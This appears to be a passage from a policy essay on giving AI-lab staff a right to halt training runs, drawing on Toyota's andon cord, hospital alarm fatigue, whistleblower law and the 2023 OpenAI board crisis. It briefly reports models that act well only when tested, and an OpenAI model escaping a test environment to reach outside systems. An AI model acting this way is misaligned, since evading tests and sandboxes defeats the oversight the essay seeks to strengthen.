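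The company would also have to pay for enough reviewers. NUMMI had a leader for every handful of workers, and an AI developer would need people who understood the run and were available at night and on weekends. If the only qualified reviewer was asleep, an alert that would otherwise cause little disruption would turn into a pause.

Toyota's system depends on faults being visible, which is the hardest part for AI developers to copy. Some problems in training are nearly as easy to check as a loose bolt, like the network requests in the earlier example. But an engineer may suspect that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and behaves well only when it detects a test. Checking that suspicion could take weeks of experiments. A reviewer who has to decide by the next checkpoint must either dismiss a concern that nobody has disproved or allow a halt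 that could cost tens of millions of dollars. Bad-faith halts are also easier to sustain in such cases, because the person who ordered one can't be expected to show a visible fault.

Toyota had a milder form of this problem in its own offices. In 2007 it decided that every department should adopt the principle behind the cord, which is to stop and fix a fault where it arises. *Applying the Jidoka concept to white-collar departments* (Manabe, Heller and Marinov, 2026) reports that the factory methods did not transfer directly, mainly because office staff work with information rather than objects they can inspect. Toyota responded by breaking office work into single decisions. For each one, staff write down what information they need before they start and what a good result looks like, and pass the work on only if it meets that standard.

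An AI developer could similarly write down, before a run begins, the range of test results the model should show at each stage. An engineer could then halt the run if a result fell outside that range, and a reviewer could check the result within minutes. This would make some halts as easy to judge as a pull of the cord at Toyota, but it wouldn't cover dangers that nobody had thought to write down, which are a large part of the reason for having a right to halt.

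### When there are too many alerts

Alerts that are easy to trigger can become so common that people stop taking them seriously. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. Each bed produced an average of 187 audible alarms a day, more than the daily number of alerts on the whole final assembly line at NUMMI. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false.

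Frequent needless alarms seem to make nurses respond more slowly. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital, where 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. Some of the delay may have had other causes, since nurses who hear more alarms may also be busier.

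In a laboratory experiment that avoids that difficulty, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted volunteers' work with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Around nine in ten volunteers matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were genuine, so people whose alarms were usually false ignored most of them.

Alarm fatigue weakens the earlier case for tolerating many mistaken halts. In that example, a halt cost $5 million and had a 3% chance of being justified, but prevented $15 million of losses on average. If reviewers grow tired of false alarms and investigate only a third of the halts properly, lifting the rest without finding the hazard, the average benefit falls to $5 million and the company only breaks even. If they properly investigated only 3% of halts, matching the share that were justified as the volunteers did, the halts would lose money.

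Toyota's workers pull the cord often, but most pulls probably concern a real problem, such as a missing part or a worker who has fallen behind, so team leaders have little reason to assume that the next pull is a false alarm. The group leaders Silva described ignored pulls anyway, and he blamed pressure to keep the line moving, not false alarms. Reviewers at an AI developer would face similar pressure from managers with a release date to meet, and a high share of the alerts they reviewed would also be mistaken.

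A developer could make careless reviews easier to spot by requiring whoever clears an alert to record what they checked. It could also insert a few test alerts based on known faults and count how many the reviewers caught. Merging alerts about the same log entry would leave fewer to review without preventing anyone from raising one. Capping the number of alerts each engineer may raise per month would be simpler, but an engineer who had used up the allowance on honest mistakes could not then report a real hazard.

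## Britain's removal of the good-faith test for whistleblowers

From 1999 to 2013, British whistleblowers could lose all legal protection if an employment tribunal found that they had the wrong motive, even if their reports were honest. Parliament then removed this good-faith test. An AI developer must likewise decide whether to protect someone who honestly believes a model is dangerous but also wants to hurt a rival.

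### The good-faith condition

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers from dismissal and other mistreatment for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing, including crimes and dangers to health and safety. The worker needs only a reasonable belief that the information points to wrongdoing, so a mistaken report can qualify. Until 2013, the worker also had to make most kinds of report "in good faith", which the Act did not define.

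The Court of Appeal settled the meaning of "good faith" in *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* (2004). Mrs Street, an administrator, accused the centre's manager of fraud involving a secret account and of taking trips abroad during working time, according to Thompsons Solicitors' *Blowing the whistle*. Personnel Today's *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers Centre* reports that she then refused to cooperate with an independent investigation, which cleared the manager and criticised her. The centre dismissed her.

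The employment tribunal accepted that Street believed her allegations and did not want personal gain. She lost anyway because she had acted out of antagonism towards the manager, according to Brightmine's *Public interest disclosure*. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision, but said that a tribunal should find a lack of good faith only if an ulterior motive was the main one. For reports to outsiders, the Act already required workers to believe their allegations and not to seek personal gain, so a good-faith condition that meant only honesty would have added nothing.

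An engineer in Street's position might reasonably believe that a hazard is real but halt the run because she dislikes the person leading it. A company that promised immunity for "good faith" and followed the *Street* decision could still punish her.

### The Shipman Inquiry and the 2013 reform

The Shipman Inquiry (2005) examined how Harold Shipman, a family doctor, was able to murder at least 215 patients. It recommended that the government consider amending the 1998 Act to give more protection to people who disclose information in the public interest. Its chair, Dame Janet Smith, favoured removing the good-faith condition. She argued that the public needs to hear about a danger whatever the informant's motives, and that people may keep quiet if they expect others to attack their motives.

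In Shipman's own case, Linda Reynolds, a doctor at a nearby practice, told the coroner in March 1998 that too many of his patients were dying. The police investigated badly and found nothing, and Shipman killed three more people before his arrest. A lawyer could have suggested that Reynolds had an ulterior motive, such as resentment of a competitor, but her motive would have had no bearing on how many patients had died.

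The inquiry also proposed a procedure for complaints about doctors, which an AI developer could adapt. Trained staff would first separate purely private grievances from complaints that raised a question about the quality of care. Investigators from outside the local health body would then examine the complaints about care, and would have to say if conflicting evidence prevented them from reaching a conclusion. A reviewer who follows that last rule is less likely to treat an unproven hazard as a false alarm.

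Parliament changed the test in the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*. By then, employers had a different objection to the law, because a 2002 decision had suggested that workers could claim whistleblower protection for complaints about their own employment contracts. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, some lawyers responded by adding a whistleblowing claim to any unfair-dismissal case, however weak the supposed disclosure.

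The Act therefore requires workers to reasonably believe that their report is in the public interest. The official notes give underpaid holiday pay as an example of a matter that is normally personal. According to 11KBW, a set of barristers' chambers, the government removed the good-faith condition because it did not want workers to have to pass both tests. A tribunal that finds bad faith can now reduce the worker's compensation by up to 25%, but it can't reject the claim for that reason.

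Suppose a worker with a valid claim would receive £40,000, but there is a 20% chance that the tribunal will decide the worker acted mainly out of spite. The reform raises the expected award from £32,000 to at least £38,000. If the worker's spite is obvious and the chance of that finding is 80%, the expected award rises from £8,000 to at least £32,000. The reform therefore helps openly hostile reporters most. They still need a reasonable belief in the wrongdoing, so their employers may learn something useful from them.

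The 2013 Act also lets whistleblowers sue colleagues who mistreat them at work because of the report, and sue the employer as well. The employer has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent the mistreatment. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule for colleagues who punish an engineer for stopping their project.

### Cases since the reform

Tribunals have had to distinguish workers' beliefs from their motives. The leading judgment on the public-interest test is *Chesterton Global Ltd & Anor v Nurmohamed & Anor* (2017), reported by Employment Cases Update. Mr Nurmohamed, a manager at an estate agency, alleged that misstated accounts had reduced the commission of about 100 managers, including his own. The tribunal acknowledged that "the person Mr Nurmohamed was most concerned about was himself" (quoted in *Michael Duggan QC on whistleblowing*), but still ruled for him because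 he also had other managers in mind.

The Court of Appeal held that a worker must genuinely and reasonably believe that the report serves the public interest, but the public interest need not be their main reason for reporting. The court suggested considering how many people the wrongdoing affects, how seriously it affects them, whether it was deliberate and who was responsible. A reviewer can examine all of these factors without judging the worker's character.

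The two questions are easy to confuse, as the Employment Appeal Tribunal's decision in *Elena Bibescu v Clare Jenner Limited t/a Jenner's* (2026) illustrates. Bibescu's employer had concerns about her performance as an accountant and asked a subcontractor to review her work. She objected, reporting that he appeared to be disqualified as a company director and did not belong to a recognised accounting body. The employer later dismissed her for poor performance, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Whistleblowing*.

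The original tribunal decided that her disclosures were not in the public interest because she wanted to avoid dismissal. The appeal tribunal called this an error of law (Willans, *The significance of good faith & public interest in whistleblowing claims*, 2026). The original tribunal should have asked whether she genuinely believed the disclosures were in the public interest, and then whether someone in her position could reasonably believe so (Nicholls, *EAT reviews “state of mind” element of s43B*, 2026). She could have held that belief even if her only motive was to discredit the subcontractor.

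The law firm Magrath reports that the appeal tribunal still upheld the rejection of Bibescu's dismissal claim because she was dismissed mainly for her performance. The tribunal sent only her claim about other mistreatment back for a new hearing. A company can therefore protect someone who makes a self-interested report and still dismiss them for other reasons, such as poor performance.

It is hard to measure whether the reform encouraged more people to speak up. In July 2013, a month after it took effect, the government introduced tribunal fees of up to £1,200 for whistleblowing claims. Employment claims of all kinds fell sharply, and the fees lasted until the Supreme Court struck them down in 2017. Claim counts also omit workers who reported a problem and never needed to sue.

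Legal protection may matter less to workers than the threat of retaliation, because a better chance of winning in court does little to reassure someone who expects to lose their job first. The Freedom to Speak Up Review, which examined whistleblowing in the National Health Service, concluded that the law at best offers remedies after the harm has happened. These remedies are hard for workers to obtain and often come too late to help much.

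### The European test

The EU Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, disregards motive more fully than British law does. It protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true when they reported it and that it concerned a breach the directive covers. Its introductory text states that their motives should be irrelevant to whether they receive protection. Since August 2026, the directive has also covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act.

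The directive treats false reports more severely than British law does. Member states must set penalties for people who knowingly report false information and provide for compensation to anyone harmed by it. People who make an honest mistake keep their protection. The penalties require proof that the person knew the information was false, so failing to prove an allegation isn't enough.

Sincere but careless reporters may lose protection because their grounds were not reasonable. Germany's whistleblower law of 2023 also makes people liable for damage caused by grossly negligent false reports. A similar rule for safety halts would deter people from acting on rumours, but an engineer with an ambiguous test result might worry about having to pay for days of idle machines.

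### California's law and the federal bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report concerns at companies that develop frontier AI (the most capable models). To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act sets no test of motive and no separate penalty for employees' false reports, but an employee who invents a danger lacks the belief required for protection.

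SB 53 limits whistleblower protection mainly by the size of the danger and the employee's job. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The new protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a problem while doing other work may not qualify.

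*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper argues that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. Under SB 53's danger test, the employee would have needed reasonable cause to fear harm on a catastrophic scale. An employee whose belief is honest, reasonable and correct can therefore still lack protection because the expected harm is too small.

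The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill led by Senator Chuck Grassley, would cover smaller dangers. It would protect people who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of federal law on AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, many serious AI risks are not illegal, so a law that protected only reports of lawbreaking would not protect people who report those risks. The bill has no motive test and no penalty of its own for false reports, but lying to a federal agency is already a crime.

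The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) has made little progress. It went to committee on 15 May 2025, the day Grassley introduced it, and was still there in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Senate Democrats blocked that bill in July over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026).

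The whistleblower section of the Great American AI Act, a draft released in June 2026, would protect any employer's workers who report AI-related violations of federal law, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026). A worker who won a retaliation case could get their job back and double their lost pay. But the section would not cover reports of dangers that break no law, so it would do little for an engineer worried about a new kind of model behaviour.

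In July, sponsors from both parties introduced a separate House bill drawn from that draft, but *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes its main contents as audits and transparency reports. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

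| Rule | What the reporter must believe | Does motive matter? | Knowingly false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1999–2013 | Information reasonably points to wrongdoing | Yes, a mainly ulterior motive ends protection | Unprotected |
| Britain since 2013 | The same, and that reporting is in the public interest | Only to compensation, by up to 25% | Unprotected |
| EU directive | Information is true, on reasonable grounds | No | Unprotected, with penalties |
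| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic danger or breach of the act, on reasonable grounds | No | Unprotected, no separate penalty |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | A covered violation, weakness or danger, on reasonable grounds | No | Unprotected, no separate penalty |

None of these tests requires the report to turn out to be true. Under all of them, the worker's case still depends on why the employer acted. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Her reasons for objecting would not help settle why the company dismissed her.

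### The companies' own policies

AI companies can promise more than the law requires. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter arguing that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the demand after press coverage.

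In October 2024, OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which bans retaliation and gives staff several ways to report problems, including an anonymous hotline. That month Anthropic released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk. In it, Anthropic promised to let staff report possible breaches of those rules anonymously and to protect them from retaliation. The promise itself included no test of motive, belief or truth and no provision on false reports. Anthropic left the details to a separate reporting policy.

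Company policies often promise protection for concerns raised "in good faith". An employee would probably take that to mean "honestly", but a company lawyer who knows the *Street* decision might take it to include the employee's motives. A developer can avoid the ambiguity by promising to protect anyone who reasonably believes what they report, and to punish only people who knew that their report, or their reason for a halt, was false. Sincere but careless people would face no punishment, though the company could still retrain them or change their duties.

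### Should motive matter?

A motive test would help managers most with people who have a real concern but raise it only when it benefits them. An employee who expects a bad performance review might hold back a safety concern until the day before the review, hoping to make dismissal look like retaliation. Managers who expect such tactics may oppose giving staff a strong halt right. The test would also discourage someone from searching a rival's logs for any fault serious enough to justify a halt.

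But a test that penalises people for the timing of a true warning, or for making it out of spite, gives them a reason to keep it to themselves, and the company would then learn about the fault later or not at all. If the company only wants to stop poor performers from using a report to protect their jobs, it can do what Bibescu's employer did and show that performance was the main reason for the dismissal. It would need to have recorded its concerns before the report arrived.

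Motives are also hard to judge because most people have several. Macfarlanes' *Whistleblowing* (2013) asks what should happen to people who want to expose wrongdoing but also want a stronger negotiating position. A tribunal applying *Street* had to decide which motive was stronger, and two reviewers could easily disagree about that even if they agreed on every fact.

The problem someone reports can also cause their hostility. An engineer whose manager repeatedly ignores warnings about weak tests may well come to dislike that manager. By the time the engineer halts a run, their old messages will contain plenty of evidence of a grudge. A motive test would therefore be hardest on people who had tried the normal channels first, while someone with no history of complaints would look impartial.

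Examining a reporter's motives can mean examining their character. Employment Cases Update reports a 2010 appeal under the old test, *Meares v Medway Primary Care Trust*, in which the worker argued that her employer should have specifically told her about the accusation of bad faith before the hearing so that she could prepare. The appeal tribunal ruled that this was unnecessary because she had a proper chance to answer the substance of the accusation. At an AI developer, the evidence of motive could include private messages, quarrels or the employee's signature on a petition to slow AI development.

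A selfish motive can still be a reason to check whether someone believed in the hazard, but if the evidence supports an honest belief, the reviewer should stop examining the motive. The law firm Freshfields, in *Whistleblowers and ulterior motives*, similarly advises employers to investigate disclosures properly and not let their opinions of the whistleblower affect the investigation.

### How halts differ from reports

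A false report costs much less than a false halt. If two reviewers each spend two days on a report at $150 an hour, the review costs $4,800, about the same as two minutes of idle machines at the Llama prices used earlier. Investigators can also check a report before anyone acts on it, whereas a halt takes effect before they check it.

However, managers can ignore a report. Lau and colleagues cite a September 2026 New York Times investigation, which found that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. If a developer protected reporting but gave staff no right to call a halt, its managers could dismiss warnings in the same way.

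The higher cost is a good reason to demand more evidence as a halt gets longer. But once reviewers know what the person who called the halt saw and believed, that person's spite does not make the hazard less likely. The British argument against a motive test therefore applies to halts too, and it supports immunity for anyone who honestly and reasonably believed there was a hazard, even if they also hoped to gain something.

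The 25% reduction is harder to copy, since a halt normally earns no compensation. A developer could apply it to rewards instead. Suppose an engineer would lose $5,000 if a halt proved mistaken and receive a $50,000 bonus if it proved right. By the earlier formula, halting is worthwhile for the engineer if the probability that the halt is right exceeds about 9%. Cutting the bonus by a quarter because of a selfish motive would raise this threshold to about 12%, so it would deter few useful halts. But an engineer might fear an insulting finding about their character much more than the loss of money.

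Reducing what people can gain from a halt would be better. In the earlier example, deterring an employee who gained $50,000 from delaying a rival took a penalty above $100,000. If the company cut that gain to $10,000 by barring the employee's team from using the idle machines, a penalty just above $20,000 would be enough. The company could apply the bar automatically after every halt, so nobody would have to determine why an employee ordered it.

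## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back four days later. The episode is the nearest precedent for emergency authority at an AI developer being drawn into a factional dispute, although the board did not halt a model and its power over the chief executive was much blunter than the vetoes over training runs that OpenAI gave executives in 2026. A few people suddenly used a power meant to protect the public, colleagues questioned their motives almost at once, and a law firm later reviewed their actions.

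### From dismissal to return

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled both. According to OpenAI's announcement of the dismissal (2023), most of the directors were independent, and the independent directors held no shares in the company. The bylaws let a majority remove any director without warning or a formal meeting.

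Four of the six directors used that power against the other two, Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. In their announcement, they gave no examples and only one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", hindering its work. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

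Brockman and several senior researchers resigned that day. Murati soon tried to rehire Altman, and on 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, then hired Altman and Brockman to run a new research team. On 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board did. They could have gone to Microsoft, which was "ready to welcome all of us", Altman told staff in a message published in Altman and Taylor's *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*.

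Murati was the first to sign the letter, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article that draws on Karen Hao's history of OpenAI. Sutskever signed too. The board decided on 21 November to rehire Altman, and he was reinstated by the next day. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers.

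### Explanations under oath

Much of the board's case did not come out in court until spring 2026, when a jury in Oakland heard Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission.

Toner testified that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior", not any single event (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. According to RTÉ, he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors. McCauley testified to "repeated crisis events" and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice,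 2026).

Murati's testimony is harder to dismiss as resentment at losing, because she had helped to bring Altman back. She testified that he would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But she now runs her own AI company, so she isn't a neutral witness either. Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

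Safety came up in these explanations mostly as a question of honesty. In 2024, Toner said publicly that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. At the trial, Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was answering a hypothetical question, and Musk's side had paid him at least $300,000, so his answer isn't evidence that the incident happened. But he applied the same principle that protects a mistaken halt, which is to judge a decision by what people knew when they made it.

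The jury in Musk's lawsuit sided with OpenAI within two hours, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict does not settle whether Altman misled the directors, because the case was about the company's mission and OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late.

### The WilmerHale review

As part of the deal for his return, Altman agreed to an investigation. Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw it, and in December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. In March 2024, OpenAI published a short summary of the findings and announced the same day that Altman would rejoin the board.

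WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors. According to the summary, the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or from worries about the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but had moved quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that the review had also concluded that the board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

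The summary covers the directors' conduct but contains almost nothing about whether the hazard, Altman's alleged dishonesty, was real. WilmerHale concluded that the November announcement accurately recounted the board's reasons. This shows that the directors reported their view truthfully, but the view could still have been wrong. The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" also leaves the matter open, because a chief executive's conduct can justify dismissal without requiring it.

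OpenAI has never published the full report. Lawyers had expected this. Jason de Bretteville, who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023) that companies generally gain little by publicising internal investigations. In the same article, James Park, a law professor, thought the review would help the new board make credible decisions, but warned that secrecy would make OpenAI look as if it had "something to hide". Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor, said the review felt "more like a showpiece" to reassure investors and staff. They were speaking in December 2023, so they were judging the incentives behind the review and not its findings.

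The review's secrecy mattered again before the 2026 trial, when Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI would present a one-sided summary while limiting their ability to examine the review's scope and independence, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm's OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers largely agreed to exclude the review. Her *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) let OpenAI's witnesses say that the company had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had investigated independently, because testing that claim would have required "a mini-trial on the investigation itself".

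The judge did not find WilmerHale biased, and she might have excluded a published report too. Still, OpenAI had paid for a long investigation whose findings it could not use to defend itself before the jury.

### Safety motives and personal ones

In November 2023, some reports linked the dismissal to safety and to a research project called Q*, others to Altman's commercial plans, and others to a power struggle. The board's one-sentence explanation was compatible with all of them.

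Some directors also had personal reasons to want Altman gone. He had reduced Sutskever's role in October, a month before the dismissal, and the directors had reportedly concluded that Altman gave one of them the false impression that another wanted Toner to leave the board. Sutskever's concerns seem to have begun earlier, however. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he had been considering them for about a year. His reduced role therefore can't have caused them, though it may have determined when he acted. As in the stoppages at the Brisbane school, sincere concern and a power struggle could easily have coexisted.

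Only the people who had collected or seen the year's worth of evidence could have told employees about it. Meanwhile, McCauley testified, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup".

The later testimony resolves some of this, but it doesn't separate safety from trust as clearly as the WilmerHale summary does. Directors rarely test models themselves and have to rely on what the chief executive tells them. A director who stops believing the chief executive can no longer tell whether the products are safe, and so may have a safety reason to act even if they know of no dangerous product.

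An engineer could be in the same position. Suppose she discovers that a project's leader has reported a safety test as passed when nobody ran it. She can't name a fault in the model, but nobody can rule one out. Under the Canadian decisions, a general complaint about how managers handle safety would not justify a refusal to work. An AI developer could be slightly more permissive and allow a halt when someone can identify a specific safety result that is false or missing. A reviewer could check that claim quickly, without having to decide whether the engineer also disliked the leader.

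Few employees may have cared about the board's motive, because they may have wanted Altman back whatever he had done. In that case, confusion about the motive did not decide the outcome, but it would still have prevented anyone outside the board from judging whether the directors deserved protection.

### Whether reasons would have saved the decision

A common explanation for the board's defeat is that it gave no reasons, and Toner's testimony partly supports this. Murati had not wanted to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Mira murati sam altman musk trial ouster* (2026). Toner replied that Murati could have done so herself by telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced the board. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that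 she was the wind". The board had apparently counted on a senior insider to make its case and had nothing ready when she did not.

The rival explanation is that employees were protecting their shares and a leader they liked. When the board acted, investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Microsoft's offer to hire employees let them leave without giving up their careers. The board could not have changed either fact by explaining its decision.

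Sutskever and Murati are the best evidence for this view, because knowing the reasons for the dismissal did not keep them on the board's side. They knew the case against Altman as well as anyone, having supplied much of it, but both signed the letter demanding that the board resign. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati gave a similar account in June 2026, saying that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026).

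Their motives may not have been financial, but shareholders had a lot of money at stake in the company's survival. ABC7 News reported that Sutskever told the court his stake was worth about $7 billion, at a time when OpenAI was valued at $852 billion. At the 2023 price, the same fraction of the company would have been worth about $700 million. Money doesn't seem to have been his only concern, though, since he had once turned down a $6 million salary at Google to join OpenAI.

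If a full explanation had persuaded a third of the people who signed to stay, about 500 of the 770 employees would still have been threatening to leave, and the board would probably still have lost. But around 270 would have been willing to stay, which might have given the board enough support to bargain for an interim chief executive or an inquiry before Altman returned.

Timing also matters, because signing becomes easier to justify as more colleagues sign. Once most of the staff are ready to leave, someone who half believes the board has little to gain by staying. Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The 745 signatures therefore overstate how many people were sure the board was wrong. An explanation on the first day would have reached employees before most had committed themselves, and by the third day it was probably too late.

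The evidence doesn't show that silence alone defeated the board, but by not explaining its decision the board lost whatever chance it had of persuading people. An explanation should matter more in an ordinary halt. Stopping a training run for an afternoon doesn't threaten the value of anyone's shares, so colleagues are freer to listen. A halt of several months might threaten it, and the person who ordered the halt could then face the same kind of revolt even after explaining it well.

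The directors may have kept quiet to protect the employees who had confided in them, or because their lawyers advised it. A developer can allow for both concerns by having the person who halts work give the full reasons to a reviewer in confidence and a shorter version to colleagues. The shorter version should still contain a claim that somebody can check, such as "The model reached an outside server at 2 p.m." A statement like "I have lost confidence in this project" is too vague to check, as the board's announcement was.

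Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal allows an hour for the written justification because urgent halts can't wait for a polished explanation. OpenAI's directors, however, had discussed the dismissal for weeks and could have prepared a justification in advance. They could also have suspended Altman while lawyers examined the evidence, which would have been the equivalent of a short halt. Altman could still have rallied the staff, but the board would have been defending an inquiry rather than a final decision.

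### Who chooses the reviewer

Taylor and Summers got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back. D'Angelo, the only remaining director who had voted to dismiss him, was not on their committee. WilmerHale briefed the committee several times before finishing its review. Anyone who already doubted the new board had grounds to doubt a review that it had commissioned and published only in summary. This doesn't prove that the lawyers favoured Altman, and some of their findings were awkward for him, such as the conclusion that the old board had acted within its powers.

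That doubt can make a review much less persuasive. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that an executive seriously misled a board. A reviewer the outsider trusts would clear 90% of innocent executives and 20% of guilty ones, so if that reviewer clears the executive, the outsider's estimate of guilt falls to about 18%. But if the outsider believes that a reviewer chosen by the executive's allies would clear 95% of innocent executives and 70% of guilty ones, being cleared by that reviewer lowers the estimate only to about 42%. An innocent executive then gets little benefit from the report, even if the reviewer was fair.

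It is unclear how much of the distrust of WilmerHale's review came from the choice of reviewer. Musk was a competitor trying to win a lawsuit, and the lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Law were more concerned with the review's secrecy and purpose. Nearly all the staff had demanded Altman's return, so if loyalty and shares explain the outcome, most of them would probably have accepted any reviewer who left him in place. Even so, many employees and executives had reportedly expected a written report. This episode therefore supports publishing findings more strongly than it supports any particular way of choosing reviewers.

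A company can easily arrange for independent reviewers if it does so early. An AI developer could name them before any halt, when nobody knows which side they will favor, and bar managers from replacing them during a dispute. If a dispute has already begun, each side could choose one reviewer, as on Canada's workplace safety committees, or the weaker side could choose the expert, as the union council did at Hanford. The reviewers could then publish their findings on the hazard and on the conduct of the person who ordered the halt, leaving out names and trade secrets.

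The timing of reviews also matters for good-faith immunity. Toner and McCauley left the board in November 2023, almost four months before WilmerHale's finding of good faith. A promise of immunity might not have covered them, since they were directors negotiating a settlement rather than employees facing discipline. But an engineer deciding whether to halt a run would notice that they lost their positions before anyone had examined their conduct. Canada's rule that punishment must wait until the reviews are over would prevent this for employees, if the company also bars managers from forcing them out in the meantime.

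## OpenAI's 2026 rules for pausing training

When OpenAI's directors lost trust in Altman in 2023, they went straight to dismissing him. A month later, the company published its Preparedness Framework, a policy for severe risks from new models that let the board reverse management's decisions. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary, welcomed this as an alternative to firing the chief executive but raised the concern that the structure contained no veto points. The rules OpenAI published in August, September and November 2026 are the most detailed halt rules from any AI developer. They provide for vetoes, automatic pauses and a faster way to stop a training run.

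### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI halted work several times in 2026, partly because models in training or testing had reached outside systems that were supposed to be closed to them. After the first incident, in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research machines for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff reviewed each job before letting it resume.

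On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached "Critical", the highest category of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many smaller jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment work moving first.

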